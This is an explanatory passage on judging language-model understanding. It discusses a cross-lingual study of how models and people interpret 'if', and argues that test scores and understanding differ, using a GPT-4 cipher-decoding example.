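For example, Morosi and colleagues compared how 25 models and 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish interpret "if". In one story, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he doesn't mow it. Strictly, her sentence leaves open whether he got the money, since she might have paid him for something else. But people typically take her to mean that he gets it only if he mows the lawn. Some models followed the strict logic perfectly but missed this inference. They understood what "if" contributes to the truth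 of a sentence, but not everything that people use it to convey.

Some errors matter more than others, so a model's degree of understanding isn't the same as its percentage on a test. One wrong letter in a long message hardly counts against a model's grasp of ciphers. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse counts heavily, because the model largely ignored the coded text and produced something that sounded plausible. Its accuracy on improbable messages confirms that it often failed to apply the method. The few errors that the best models of late 2026 make on easy written questions are mostly isolated, so they are much better evidence of gaps in the models' understanding than of a general failure to understand.
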